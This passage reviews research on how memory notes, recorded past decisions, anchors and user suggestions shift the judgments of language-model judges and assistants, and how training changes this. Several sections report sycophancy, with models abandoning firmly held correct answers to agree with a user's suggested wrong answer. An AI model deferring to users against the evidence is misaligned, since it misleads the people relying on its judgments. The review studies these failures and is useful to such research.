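Writing down a remark about one occasion can turn it into a general rule. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) tested several memory systems on conversations in which an assistant made a single proposal. The systems stored the proposal as a general preference 75% of the time when the user explicitly accepted it, and 35% of the time when the user only went along with it. One system, LangMem, stored a general preference about as often when the user went along (79%) as when the user never took up the proposal (77%). A judge's note could similarly turn "this essay's argument is weak" into "this person argues weakly".

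A model can also attribute a statement to the wrong person when it writes a memory note. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), models summarised a news article that contained one line addressed to AI assistants, and Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved that line as the user's preference every time. A judge could similarly record an applicant's self-praise as its own conclusion. The study's models also inferred and saved preferences for short answers. These notes caused answers to omit critical information, and 75% to 94% of the omissions came without any warning to the user.

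Retrieval can miss a relevant note. Pulipaka and colleagues admitted only memories whose similarity to the question was above a set threshold. Raising that threshold from 0% to 60% cut the misuse of irrelevant memories from 50% of tests to none, but it increased failures to use a relevant memory from 20% to 97%.

### Recorded decisions on similar cases

Yao and colleagues had models approve or deny refund, warranty and insurance requests under written policies. They chose 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. With each request, the model saw three past cases that were near-copies of the request with a few facts changed. The experimenters varied the facts of these cases and their recorded decisions independently of each other.

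In one request, a guest wanted a refund from Airbnb because the hot water ran out after about ten minutes. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six runs. It then saw three past cases whose facts called for denial, including one where the guests had left the tap running for an hour. It never approved the refund when all three cases were recorded as "deny", and always approved it when the same cases were recorded as "approve".

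The next table gives DeepSeek's approval rates over all the requests. Without past cases, the rate was 51.5%.

| Decision recorded for the past cases | Past cases whose facts call for approval | Past cases whose facts call for denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Deny | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by 39.1 percentage points, averaged over the two columns. The facts had the opposite effect. With no decisions shown, approval was about 24 points lower beside cases that deserved approval than beside cases that deserved denial. A guest who had ten minutes of hot water seems to have little to complain about compared with one who had none. The leniency of Temkit's judges after a run of rejections may have a similar cause.

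The two influences nearly cancel out when the recorded decisions are right (40.0% against 32.1%), but they add up when the decisions are wrong, and approval then ranges from 6.4% to 76.7%. An organisation that tested its system only with correct records could therefore conclude that past cases hardly matter.

Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment with six other models. They also used a second set of past cases, which differed from the request only in the facts relevant to the rule in dispute. Each cell below gives the effect in percentage points for the original set, then for the second set.

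| Model | Effect of recorded decisions | Effect of case facts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1, +51.9 | −23.8, −12.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2, +31.3 | −22.1, −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0, +23.1 | −27.2, −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4, −3.6 | −19.0, −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3, +36.4 | −19.5, −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8, +2.3 | −12.8, −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1, −7.9 | −27.2, −41.0 |

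Four models followed the recorded decisions. The effect was indistinguishable from zero for Opus and Terra, and Sol's answers shifted slightly away from the decisions in the second set. The requests were close calls for DeepSeek and may have been easier for the larger models, which could explain why the recorded decisions affected them less. But the facts of the past cases changed the larger models' answers a great deal, so those answers were not fixed.

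The larger models ignored the recorded decisions, but seeing past cases still made their judgments worse. Three people judged a sample of the requests using only the policy. When a keyword search supplied similar cases with their correct decisions, agreement with the people's consensus fell by 19.7 points for Opus and 15.4 for Sol, compared with seeing no cases. DeepSeek's agreement rose by 20.5 points when all three recorded decisions matched the consensus and fell by 18.6 when they contradicted it. These figures come from 39 requests, most of which the policy did not clearly settle.

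Warnings reduced the effect of recorded decisions on DeepSeek but did not eliminate it. A sentence saying that past decisions might be wrong lowered the effect from 39.0 to 21.8 points, and an instruction not to rely on them lowered it to 29.1. The effect was similar whether the cases arrived in a user's message, in the model's own turn or as the result of a database lookup (40.8 to 46.3 points). In the latitude experiment, by contrast, an answer attributed to another model had no detectable effect. A recorded decision may carry authority as an official record, regardless of whose turn it appears in.

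Similarity mattered much more. Decisions on near-copies of a different request under the same policy moved approval by 6.3 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. A saved verdict on the same item would be the closest possible match, with no difference in facts to counteract it, so it may influence models such as DeepSeek even more strongly. The experiment did not test this, because it never showed a model an earlier decision on the request it was deciding.

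### Saved preferences and claims

Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether models ignore memories that should not affect their answers. Each test gave one of 18 models a set of 4 to 16 statements about a user, followed by a question. In 200 tests, a memory from one area of life could distort advice about another, such as a school experience affecting a medical answer, and the median failure rate was 53%. In another 200, a saved belief could lead the model to agree with the user when the question called for an objective answer, and the median failure rate was 97.8%.

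These rates are high partly by design. The experimenters searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a test as failed if any of three responses did. If every test were equally hard and the responses independent, a 53% rate would mean that

1 − (1 − 0.53)^(1/3) = 22%

of single responses failed. Because some tests are harder than others, the true share lies somewhere between 22% and 53%. The same calculation for saved beliefs gives 72% to 97.8%. The memories did matter, since swapping them at random between tests reduced the first kind of failure by a factor of 2 to 12.

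A saved verdict does most harm when it conflicts with the evidence. Liu and Ding (2026), in *What to Admit and How to Present*, tested this with 300 questions in which a stored claim contradicted evidence in the prompt. When the software inserted the memories word for word, the claim misled DeepSeek V4 Pro 91.7% of the time. Systems that assessed what each memory was good for, then filtered and labelled the memories, lowered this only to between 82% and 85%. Without memories, the rate was zero. The claims came from the user, so the result may not apply to a model's own verdicts, but it shows that a model can fail to use evidence that is in its context.

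The experimenters also tested whether the way memories are presented affects how often answers fail. A model first ruled on which memories applied to each question and what the answer could use them for. The experimenters saved these rulings and used them to build two prompts, which listed the same memories under different headings. Over 1,200 pairs of answers, the failure rates differed by 0.8 percentage points (p = 0.43), with a 95% interval from 2.7 points in favour of one layout to 1.0 in favour of the other.

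This result is narrow. Both layouts sorted the memories under headings that explained their permitted use, so the experiment didn't test a plain list or a paragraph of prose. One model wrote all the answers, with reasoning switched off, and one LLM judge scored them. The saved rulings were about which memories to use, not the quality of a text or a person, so the experiment can't show whether a saved verdict of "weak argument" would have the same effect as one of "probably a weak argument".

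Leaving memories out had a clearer benefit. In a separate test with the same instructions and labels, excluding the memories that an earlier step had scored as least relevant lowered the rate of inappropriate influence from 42.5% to 25.0%. But on questions where a stored preference should have shaped the answer, filtering raised the share of answers that failed to apply it from 14.7% to at least 20%.

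### Leaving out a model's own past replies

A memory note usually replaces a longer conversation. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a conversation a model needs. They had four models answer the next message in real conversations between people and chatbots, with all or part of the history in context. GPT-5 then compared the answers.

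Replacing each earlier chatbot reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full history, and sometimes better. Replacing the replies with a placeholder lowered quality modestly, while deleting the whole history lowered it substantially. So little context was enough partly because 36.4% of the later messages made sense on their own.

Earlier replies also caused errors. When GPT-5.2 had the full history, a classifier found mistakes or habits carried over from earlier replies in 104 of 729 responses (14.3%). In one example, a user asked for a different way to plot data, and the new code kept a setting from the old method. Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length for the 96 responses in the three most common categories. The classifier no longer flagged any of those 96.

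This shows that context length was not the cause. It is weaker evidence about anything else, because a model can't repeat a mistake that is no longer in its context. The study also doesn't report rerunning those 96 responses with the original history, so some of the errors might have disappeared by chance. In one case GPT-5.2 apologised for the unrelated text in its "earlier replies", which suggests that a model may treat whatever appears in its turns as its own work. Most of the original replies were not its own either, since they came from the recorded conversations.

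The study measured the quality of replies, not the consistency of verdicts. A one-sentence summary can evidently preserve what a chatbot needs to continue a conversation, but a judge may need details it leaves out. The models are also no longer current. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released up to September 2026 and found that 44% had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened, including models' difficulty with instructions spread over several turns.

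### Statements that outlast their grounds

A saved statement can become wrong without the user saying so. For instance, a user who once asked for running routes and later mentions a knee replacement has probably changed their plans. Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), a post on an AI-written blog, summarises a late-2026 study of this problem with nine models and 27,720 items. The models followed changes in preference almost perfectly when users stated them outright, but when only an event implied the change, they were right in 2.2% to 13.3% of cases, compared with 93.3% for people.

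The models did worse than guessing, so they must have systematically favoured the old preference. Barlark reports that failure to find the event in a long context was not the cause, and that more computation at answer time did not solve the problem. Some models worked out in their reasoning what the event meant but were no more likely to act on it.

Presenting the task as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation raised accuracy by 52 points, but it also made the models override preferences that users had stated explicitly. The weight a model gives to an old statement therefore depends heavily on the setting, and raising or lowering that weight in every setting reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

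The study concerns preferences, but a saved verdict could fail in the same way. A note that a supplier is reliable may survive a change of ownership because no later message explicitly contradicts it. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) examines the related question of whether models revise an answer after the support for it has gone. If a note omits the support for its verdict, a model that has only the note may be unable to tell that anything relevant has changed.

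Accumulated reading can also shift the judgment a model would reach afresh. In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), the researcher Jiayi Geng describes an experiment in which Grok-4 changed its stance on more than a quarter of political questions after reading 80,000 words of conservative political philosophy. Models generally moved toward the views they had read, and the more capable ones often moved further. The article doesn't include a baseline for how often Grok-4 changed its stance without the reading, but random variation would not produce a consistent direction.

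Geng also reports that a model may deny that its position has changed while making different choices. Asking a judge whether it still stands by its verdict is therefore a poor check for drift. Rerunning test cases in a fresh session would be better.

A saved verdict might counteract drift by reminding the model of its earlier position. The nearest evidence, from *Best Friends, Not Forever* (Wu, 2026), is discouraging. The study used 2,008 simulated conversations to test whether AI companions kept their assigned character and remembered how the relationship had developed. None of the memory settings consistently prevented failures in the four models. This may not apply to saved verdicts, since remembering a character is a looser task than keeping to one recorded conclusion.

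### Two notes about the same verdict

Suppose an LLM judge assesses a shop's claim that its headphones run for 20 hours. At first it thinks there is a 44% chance that the claim is misleading, or odds of 7 to 9. It then reads a laboratory test that measured 12 hours, a result three times as likely if the claim is misleading as if it is fair. The odds become 21 to 9, which is 70%. The judge could save either of these notes:

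- **Verdict only:** "The battery claim is misleading."
- **Verdict with grounds:** "3 March 2026: the battery claim is probably misleading (70%). Main evidence: a lab test measured 12 hours, not 20. Without that test: 44%."

In May, the laboratory withdraws the test because its headphones were faulty. The right response is to return to 44%, where the verdict no longer holds. A model with the first note can't tell that the test affected the verdict. A model with the second note has the information it needs to make the correction, and it can tell from the date that the verdict came before the withdrawal.

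The second note also guards against counting evidence twice. If a later session retrieved the laboratory test along with a bare "70%", a model might treat them as separate evidence and raise the odds to 7 to 1, or 88%. The note makes clear that the 70% already accounts for the test.

Some of these benefits have indirect support. Bui's lists, which also recorded checks and confidence, reduced unwarranted revisions, but the models had instructions on how to apply them. Yao and colleagues told DeepSeek that recorded decisions might be wrong, which reduced the decisions' influence by 44%, so a model might also defer less to a note that states 70% confidence.

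The rest is conjecture, because no published experiment seems to have tested whether a date helps, whether models lower their confidence when a recorded reason fails, or whether either kind of note makes verdicts steadier across wordings. Some models in Barlark's account understood an event but ignored it, which is a reason to doubt that recording the reasons for a verdict is enough. Even poor reasons in the fuller note could sway a later judgment, as the essays about Putin swayed GPT-4o.

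A direct test would compare both notes and the evidence-only arrangement on the same set of items. The model would answer reworded questions in fresh sessions, with and without new information that undermines the recorded evidence. With a useful note, the verdict would stay the same when only the wording changed but could change when the evidence was undermined.

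## Why the effect differs between model families

In Corbinuw's pilot, only one of three models became clearly steadier with its written verdict in view. Larger studies have found that models differ in how strongly anchors, earlier answers and objections affect them. Chance could explain some of these differences. Other possible explanations are a model's confidence in its first judgment, whether it treats the text as its own, how readily it follows the latest message, its size, and the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. These explanations overlap, since that training could change a model's confidence or how readily it follows messages.

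### Chance and measurement

If chance produced the differences between Grok, ChatGPT and Claude, they should shrink or change order when someone repeats the test with more data. That may well happen, since each value in the pilot probably came from only ten scores.

Some differences are too large to explain that way. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) had models choose between a safe and a risky option, each described either by what it would save or by what it would lose. Before choosing, a model could read up to four of seven cards with more details. The table shows how much more often each model chose the safe option under the "save" wording.

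| Model | Gap without cards (points) | Gap with up to four cards (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 66 |

Each wording had 120 runs per model, so chance can't explain why the cards helped GPT-4.1 so much and GPT-4o-mini not at all. But the study covered only four topics, and most of the cards counted against the risky option. After reading the cards, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option at least 96% of the time under either wording. It may have become consistent because the cards gave it a strong reason for one answer, and the wording might still affect its choice when the evidence is balanced.

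A model may also look resistant to anchors only because its answers are noisy. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that irrelevant or misleading hints influenced GPT-4 and GPT-4o more consistently than GPT-3.5, and suggests that GPT-3.5's answers fluctuated too much to show a steady shift. With factual hints, GPT-3.5's answers still shifted significantly on all 12 questions.

### Confidence in the original judgment

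A model that is sure of its answer should withstand more pressure before changing it than one that is nearly undecided, even if both give the pressure equal weight. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated the effect of a model's confidence from the effect of the weight it gives to pressure in 13 open models from five lineages. Each lineage included a base model, trained only to predict text, and at least one version with further training. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without an added claim such as "I think the answer is B".

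A model's lead is how strongly it prefers its own answer to the suggested one:

lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer).

The push is the amount by which the claim reduces this lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. If a claim has a push of 2, a model that gives its own answer a probability of 70% and the suggested one 20% switches, because its lead is only 1.25. A model that gives them 95% and 2% has a lead of 3.9 and keeps its answer.

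Within each model, the push varied by at most a factor of two or three between loosely and firmly held answers, while the lead grew several-fold. Further training multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20, though accuracy rose by only a few points on three of the four question sets. The trained models therefore changed their answers less often than their base versions, but they did not generally give the claims less weight.

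Confidence seems to matter for anchoring too. In earlier work cited by Owusu and colleagues, two of them (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) found that confident models can resist anchors even when wrong, and that models with low confidence remained susceptible even when accurate.

Some families may seem to benefit from a written verdict only because their judgments were already firm. Yao and colleagues checked this by comparing models on items where their leads were equal. Large differences remained when the claim came in a second message, so confidence can't be the whole explanation.

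### Whether the model treats the text as its own

Model families might also differ in how much extra weight they give to text presented as their own. If so, the differences between them should shrink when the prompt attributes the same text to someone else.

The closest evidence compares training stages instead of model families. Sanz-Guerrero found that presenting a model's answer as the user's improved the match between confidence and accuracy by up to 26% and narrowed the gap between base and instruction-tuned models. Some of the overconfidence in instruction-tuned models may therefore come from the answer being presented as their own.

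Training also affects how much weight a model gives to the source of a claim. In the OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models that Yao and colleagues tested, a claim from a professor or user eventually pushed the model two to four units more than a sentence that only mentioned the option. In the Llama 3.1 lineage, the difference stayed near its base level of about one unit. Changing the label on a written verdict might therefore matter more in some families than in others.

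Nobody seems to have directly tested why the effect differs between model families. In the latitude experiment, attributing the first answer to another model removed its effect, but Kumaran and colleagues reported that control only for Gemma.

### Obedience to the latest message

A model that weights the latest message heavily should abandon its written verdict when a new question suggests a different one, however firm the verdict was. Yao and colleagues tested something similar by sending "I think the answer is X" when the model's own answer was already in the context. The models with further training switched to the suggested wrong answer in 61% to 100% of cases, compared with 12% to 52% when the claim came before the question.

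The model families differed most on the 20% of answers they had held most firmly. All the trained OLMo-2 models gave up all of these answers, and the instruction-tuned Mistral and Llama 3.1 models gave up nearly all. Qwen2.5 gave up only about a quarter, fewer than its base version did.

Yao and colleagues call it compliance when a model gives up firmly and loosely held answers equally often, because a model weighing evidence would defend the firmly held ones more. Giving up nearly 100% of answers doesn't quite establish compliance, since an extremely forceful claim would overturn every answer even in a model that took its confidence into account. Either way, having their first answer in view did little to stop these models from abandoning it.

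An objection that offered no alternative answer had a weaker effect. The trained models dropped between 6% and 52% of their most confident answers and far more of their least confident ones, so confidence still made them more likely to keep an answer when the objection was general.

Where an instruction appears in the prompt may matter too. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas to stress different values, a different time horizon or more vivid details, without changing the facts. They then added a general instruction to steady the model by directing it to its own values. They call this instruction an anchor, although here the word means something that should hold a judgment in place.

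| Model | Flip rate without the text | Change, text before the question | Change, text after the question | Change, text in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | +0.4 points | +1.0 | −7.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | +2.1 | +2.0 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | −5.4 | −3.0 | −10.3 |

The same text made Qwen steadier in all three positions, but it made Llama and Mistral slightly less steady when it came before or after the question. The text worked best in the system prompt, which suggests that the role of a message matters as well as its position. If the effect depended only on which text came last, it should have been strongest after the question.

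Qwen also had the most room for improvement. Paraphrases that kept the same emphasis changed roughly 20% of Llama's decisions, 16% of Mistral's and 18% of Qwen's. Beyond these rates, framing added the most flips for Qwen and the fewest for Mistral, which could explain the order of the models in the last column.

The text was an instruction, not a verdict on the case, so the experiment doesn't show where a written verdict would work best. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggest that models also differ in how they treat system prompts.

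### Model size

In the study by Kapetanovic and colleagues, anchoring among the three Llama judges did not consistently rise or fall with model size, which suggests that size is not the main cause of the differences.

Size does reduce some kinds of inconsistency. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had two versions of Google's Gemma 4 compare 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people. Swapping the order of the arguments changed the preference of the smaller model, which they call 4B, in 29.9% of pairs, and that of the 31B model in about 10%. On pairs where a model's preference didn't change, the larger model agreed with human raters only slightly more often than the smaller one (80.4% versus 78.5%).

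Resistance to other people's claims seems to depend less on size. When Yao and colleagues repeated their single-message test on Llama and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters, larger base models were only slightly more confident, and the message's effect persisted at every size. Hwang and colleagues report that framing changed 86.1% of Llama 3.1 70B's decisions. This is well above chance, so the framing must have pushed the model systematically away from its original choices. A larger model can evidently be better at ignoring the order of two options and still react strongly to emphasis.

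### Training after pretraining

Developers usually train a base model on examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Many then use preference optimization, which trains the model to favour better-rated answers. If this later training causes the differences between families, versions of the same base model with different later training should show different effects.

Yao and colleagues could test this because two developers had trained the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, in different ways. After a user suggested a wrong answer, Meta's instruction-tuned version changed nearly all of its firmest answers. Tülu 3, whose training is openly documented, changed between a third and three quarters of its firmest answers, depending on the training stage. The two versions share their pretraining, so it can't explain the difference.

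No single training stage explains why models give in to a plain objection, either. Tülu 3 gave in most often after supervised fine-tuning, and preference optimization then lowered the rate. In OLMo-2, the rate rose at every stage. The common view that preference optimization creates sycophancy therefore fits OLMo-2 better than Tülu 3.

Pretraining also matters. Owusu and colleagues measured how far an irrelevant number moved a model's average answer, as a share of the range between the lowest and highest options.

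| Model | Shift toward a low anchor | Shift toward a high anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 11.2% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 14.1% | 20.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 6.3% | 2.3% |

The Qwen base model was already about three times as susceptible to anchoring as the Llama base model. Instruction tuning then made Qwen more susceptible to both low and high anchors, while it made Llama more susceptible to low anchors and less susceptible to high ones.

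Base models also rank sources in much the same way as the released versions built from them. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons, such as whether a professor's claim pushes an answer further than an unreliable stranger's, in each of five lineages and on four sets of questions. The base and released versions agreed on the direction in 196 of the 200 cases. Further training therefore seems to change how strongly a model reacts to a claim more than it changes which sources influence it most.

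### Training models to ignore a cue

Comparing existing models can't isolate a cause, because they differ in many ways at once. Changing the training of one model is a better test. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), by Chua and colleagues, introduced a method that needs no correct answers:

1. Ask the model a question without any biasing text and save its response.
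2. Add a cue to the question, such as a user's suggested answer.
3. Train the model to give the saved response to the question with the cue.

Researchers trained GPT-3.5 on prompts that suggested an answer, then tested it on that cue and eight others. The control model was trained the same way but without the cues. The first and third rows show how much more often a model gave the cued wrong answer with the cue than without it. The other two rows show how often it changed its answer.

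| Test | Original model | Control | After consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer (trained cue) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Model must explain a planted wrong answer of "its own" | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| Order of two candidate replies swapped | 51% | 48% | 49% |

Training removed 86% of the effect of suggested answers and an average of 37% of the effects of the other eight biases. It reduced the bias in the third row, which is the closest to a mistaken written verdict, by only about a quarter. GPT-3.5 learned to resist the user's suggestions much better than to re-examine an answer in its own turn. The effect of order hardly changed, perhaps because swapping the order adds no text that the model can learn to ignore.

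Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, added a version that trains the model's internal activity under the cued prompt to resemble its activity under the plain one, over the text that both prompts end with. This version and the earlier one reduced sycophancy about equally in Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Preference optimization with the same aim worked extremely well on the smallest Gemma model but worst of the tested methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the same training can evidently have very different effects in different models.

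In the newest comparison, results differed between two models even though both had the same training questions. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, applied four methods to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Chua and colleagues' method removed about three quarters or more of the trained cue's harmful effect on Gemma but was the weakest of the four on Llama. Training on a model's own answers without any cue achieved two thirds of that reduction on Gemma but made Llama follow cues more.

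All four methods also made the models less responsive to correct cues. Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong unaided and added a cue that named either the right answer or another wrong one. Training reduced the influence of both kinds of cue by about the same amount. A judge with this training might resist a misleading earlier verdict but also fail to use a correct one.

The improvement depended heavily on where the cue appeared. In training, every cue came before the question. When the cue came at the end of the prompt, the two methods that train internal activity removed less than a tenth of its harmful effect. Varying the cue's position during training helped with cues at the end, but on Llama it halved the improvement for cues at the start.

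*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, acknowledges that this training can also amplify sycophancy. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Africa and Mani of models that were already sycophantic. Because the method copies a model's existing answers, it can spread bad behavior as well as good.

### Rewarding good arguments

Training can even make the same model steadier in one role and less steady in another. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained the small Gemma 4 model to argue about 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels. For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers from an assigned ethical viewpoint, then judged every pair in both orders. Answers that won more comparisons earned a higher reward, with a penalty for length. If the preferred answer changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie.

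| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous moral choice changes with option order | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Preference between two arguments changes with their order | 29.9% | 38.5% |
| Model accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model identifies the moral of a fable correctly | 56.5% | 53.4% |

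The training halved the effect of order on moral choices but increased it when the model compared arguments. The improvement may not have extended to comparing arguments because the training rewarded the model for writing convincing answers, not for judging them consistently. The model also became more direct. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict takes the easiest premise, which is often the user's.

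The model scored its own responses for the third row, but there was also a rise (4.3 points) when the 31B model scored the same responses. Four worked examples in the prompt, without any training, reduced order flips on the moral choices to 2.1% and raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%. Decisiveness and acceptance of the user's premises may therefore increase together, whatever method is used to make the model decisive.

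Each version of the training ran only once, on one small model. Two variations, one with artificial dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, kept the improvement in moral choices but did not reduce sycophancy. These results suggest that testing a model or family in only one role is not enough to call it "consistent".

### Old models and broad names

Most of these comparisons use models that are small, old or both. Yao and colleagues worked mainly with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Chandramouli and Gernand ran their tests in November 2026 but used GPT models from 2024 and early 2025. Harshavardhan's comparison of newer models was too small to establish a pattern.

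Versions within a model family can also behave very differently. Past decisions on refunds and claims swayed Claude Haiku 5.5 but not Claude Opus 5.5, so Haiku's poor response to rule-by-rule lists is weak evidence about Claude models in general. An organisation that switches versions needs to test its judge again, even if the developer is the same.

No study found isolates why a written verdict stabilizes one family more than another. The comparison of Tülu 3 with Llama comes closest, but the two training recipes differ in many ingredients, and Yao and colleagues don't know which one matters. A more decisive experiment would be to train several copies of one base model that differ in a single ingredient, then compare their judgments across wordings with the written verdict shown and hidden. The open training data for OLMo-2 and Tülu 3 would make this possible.
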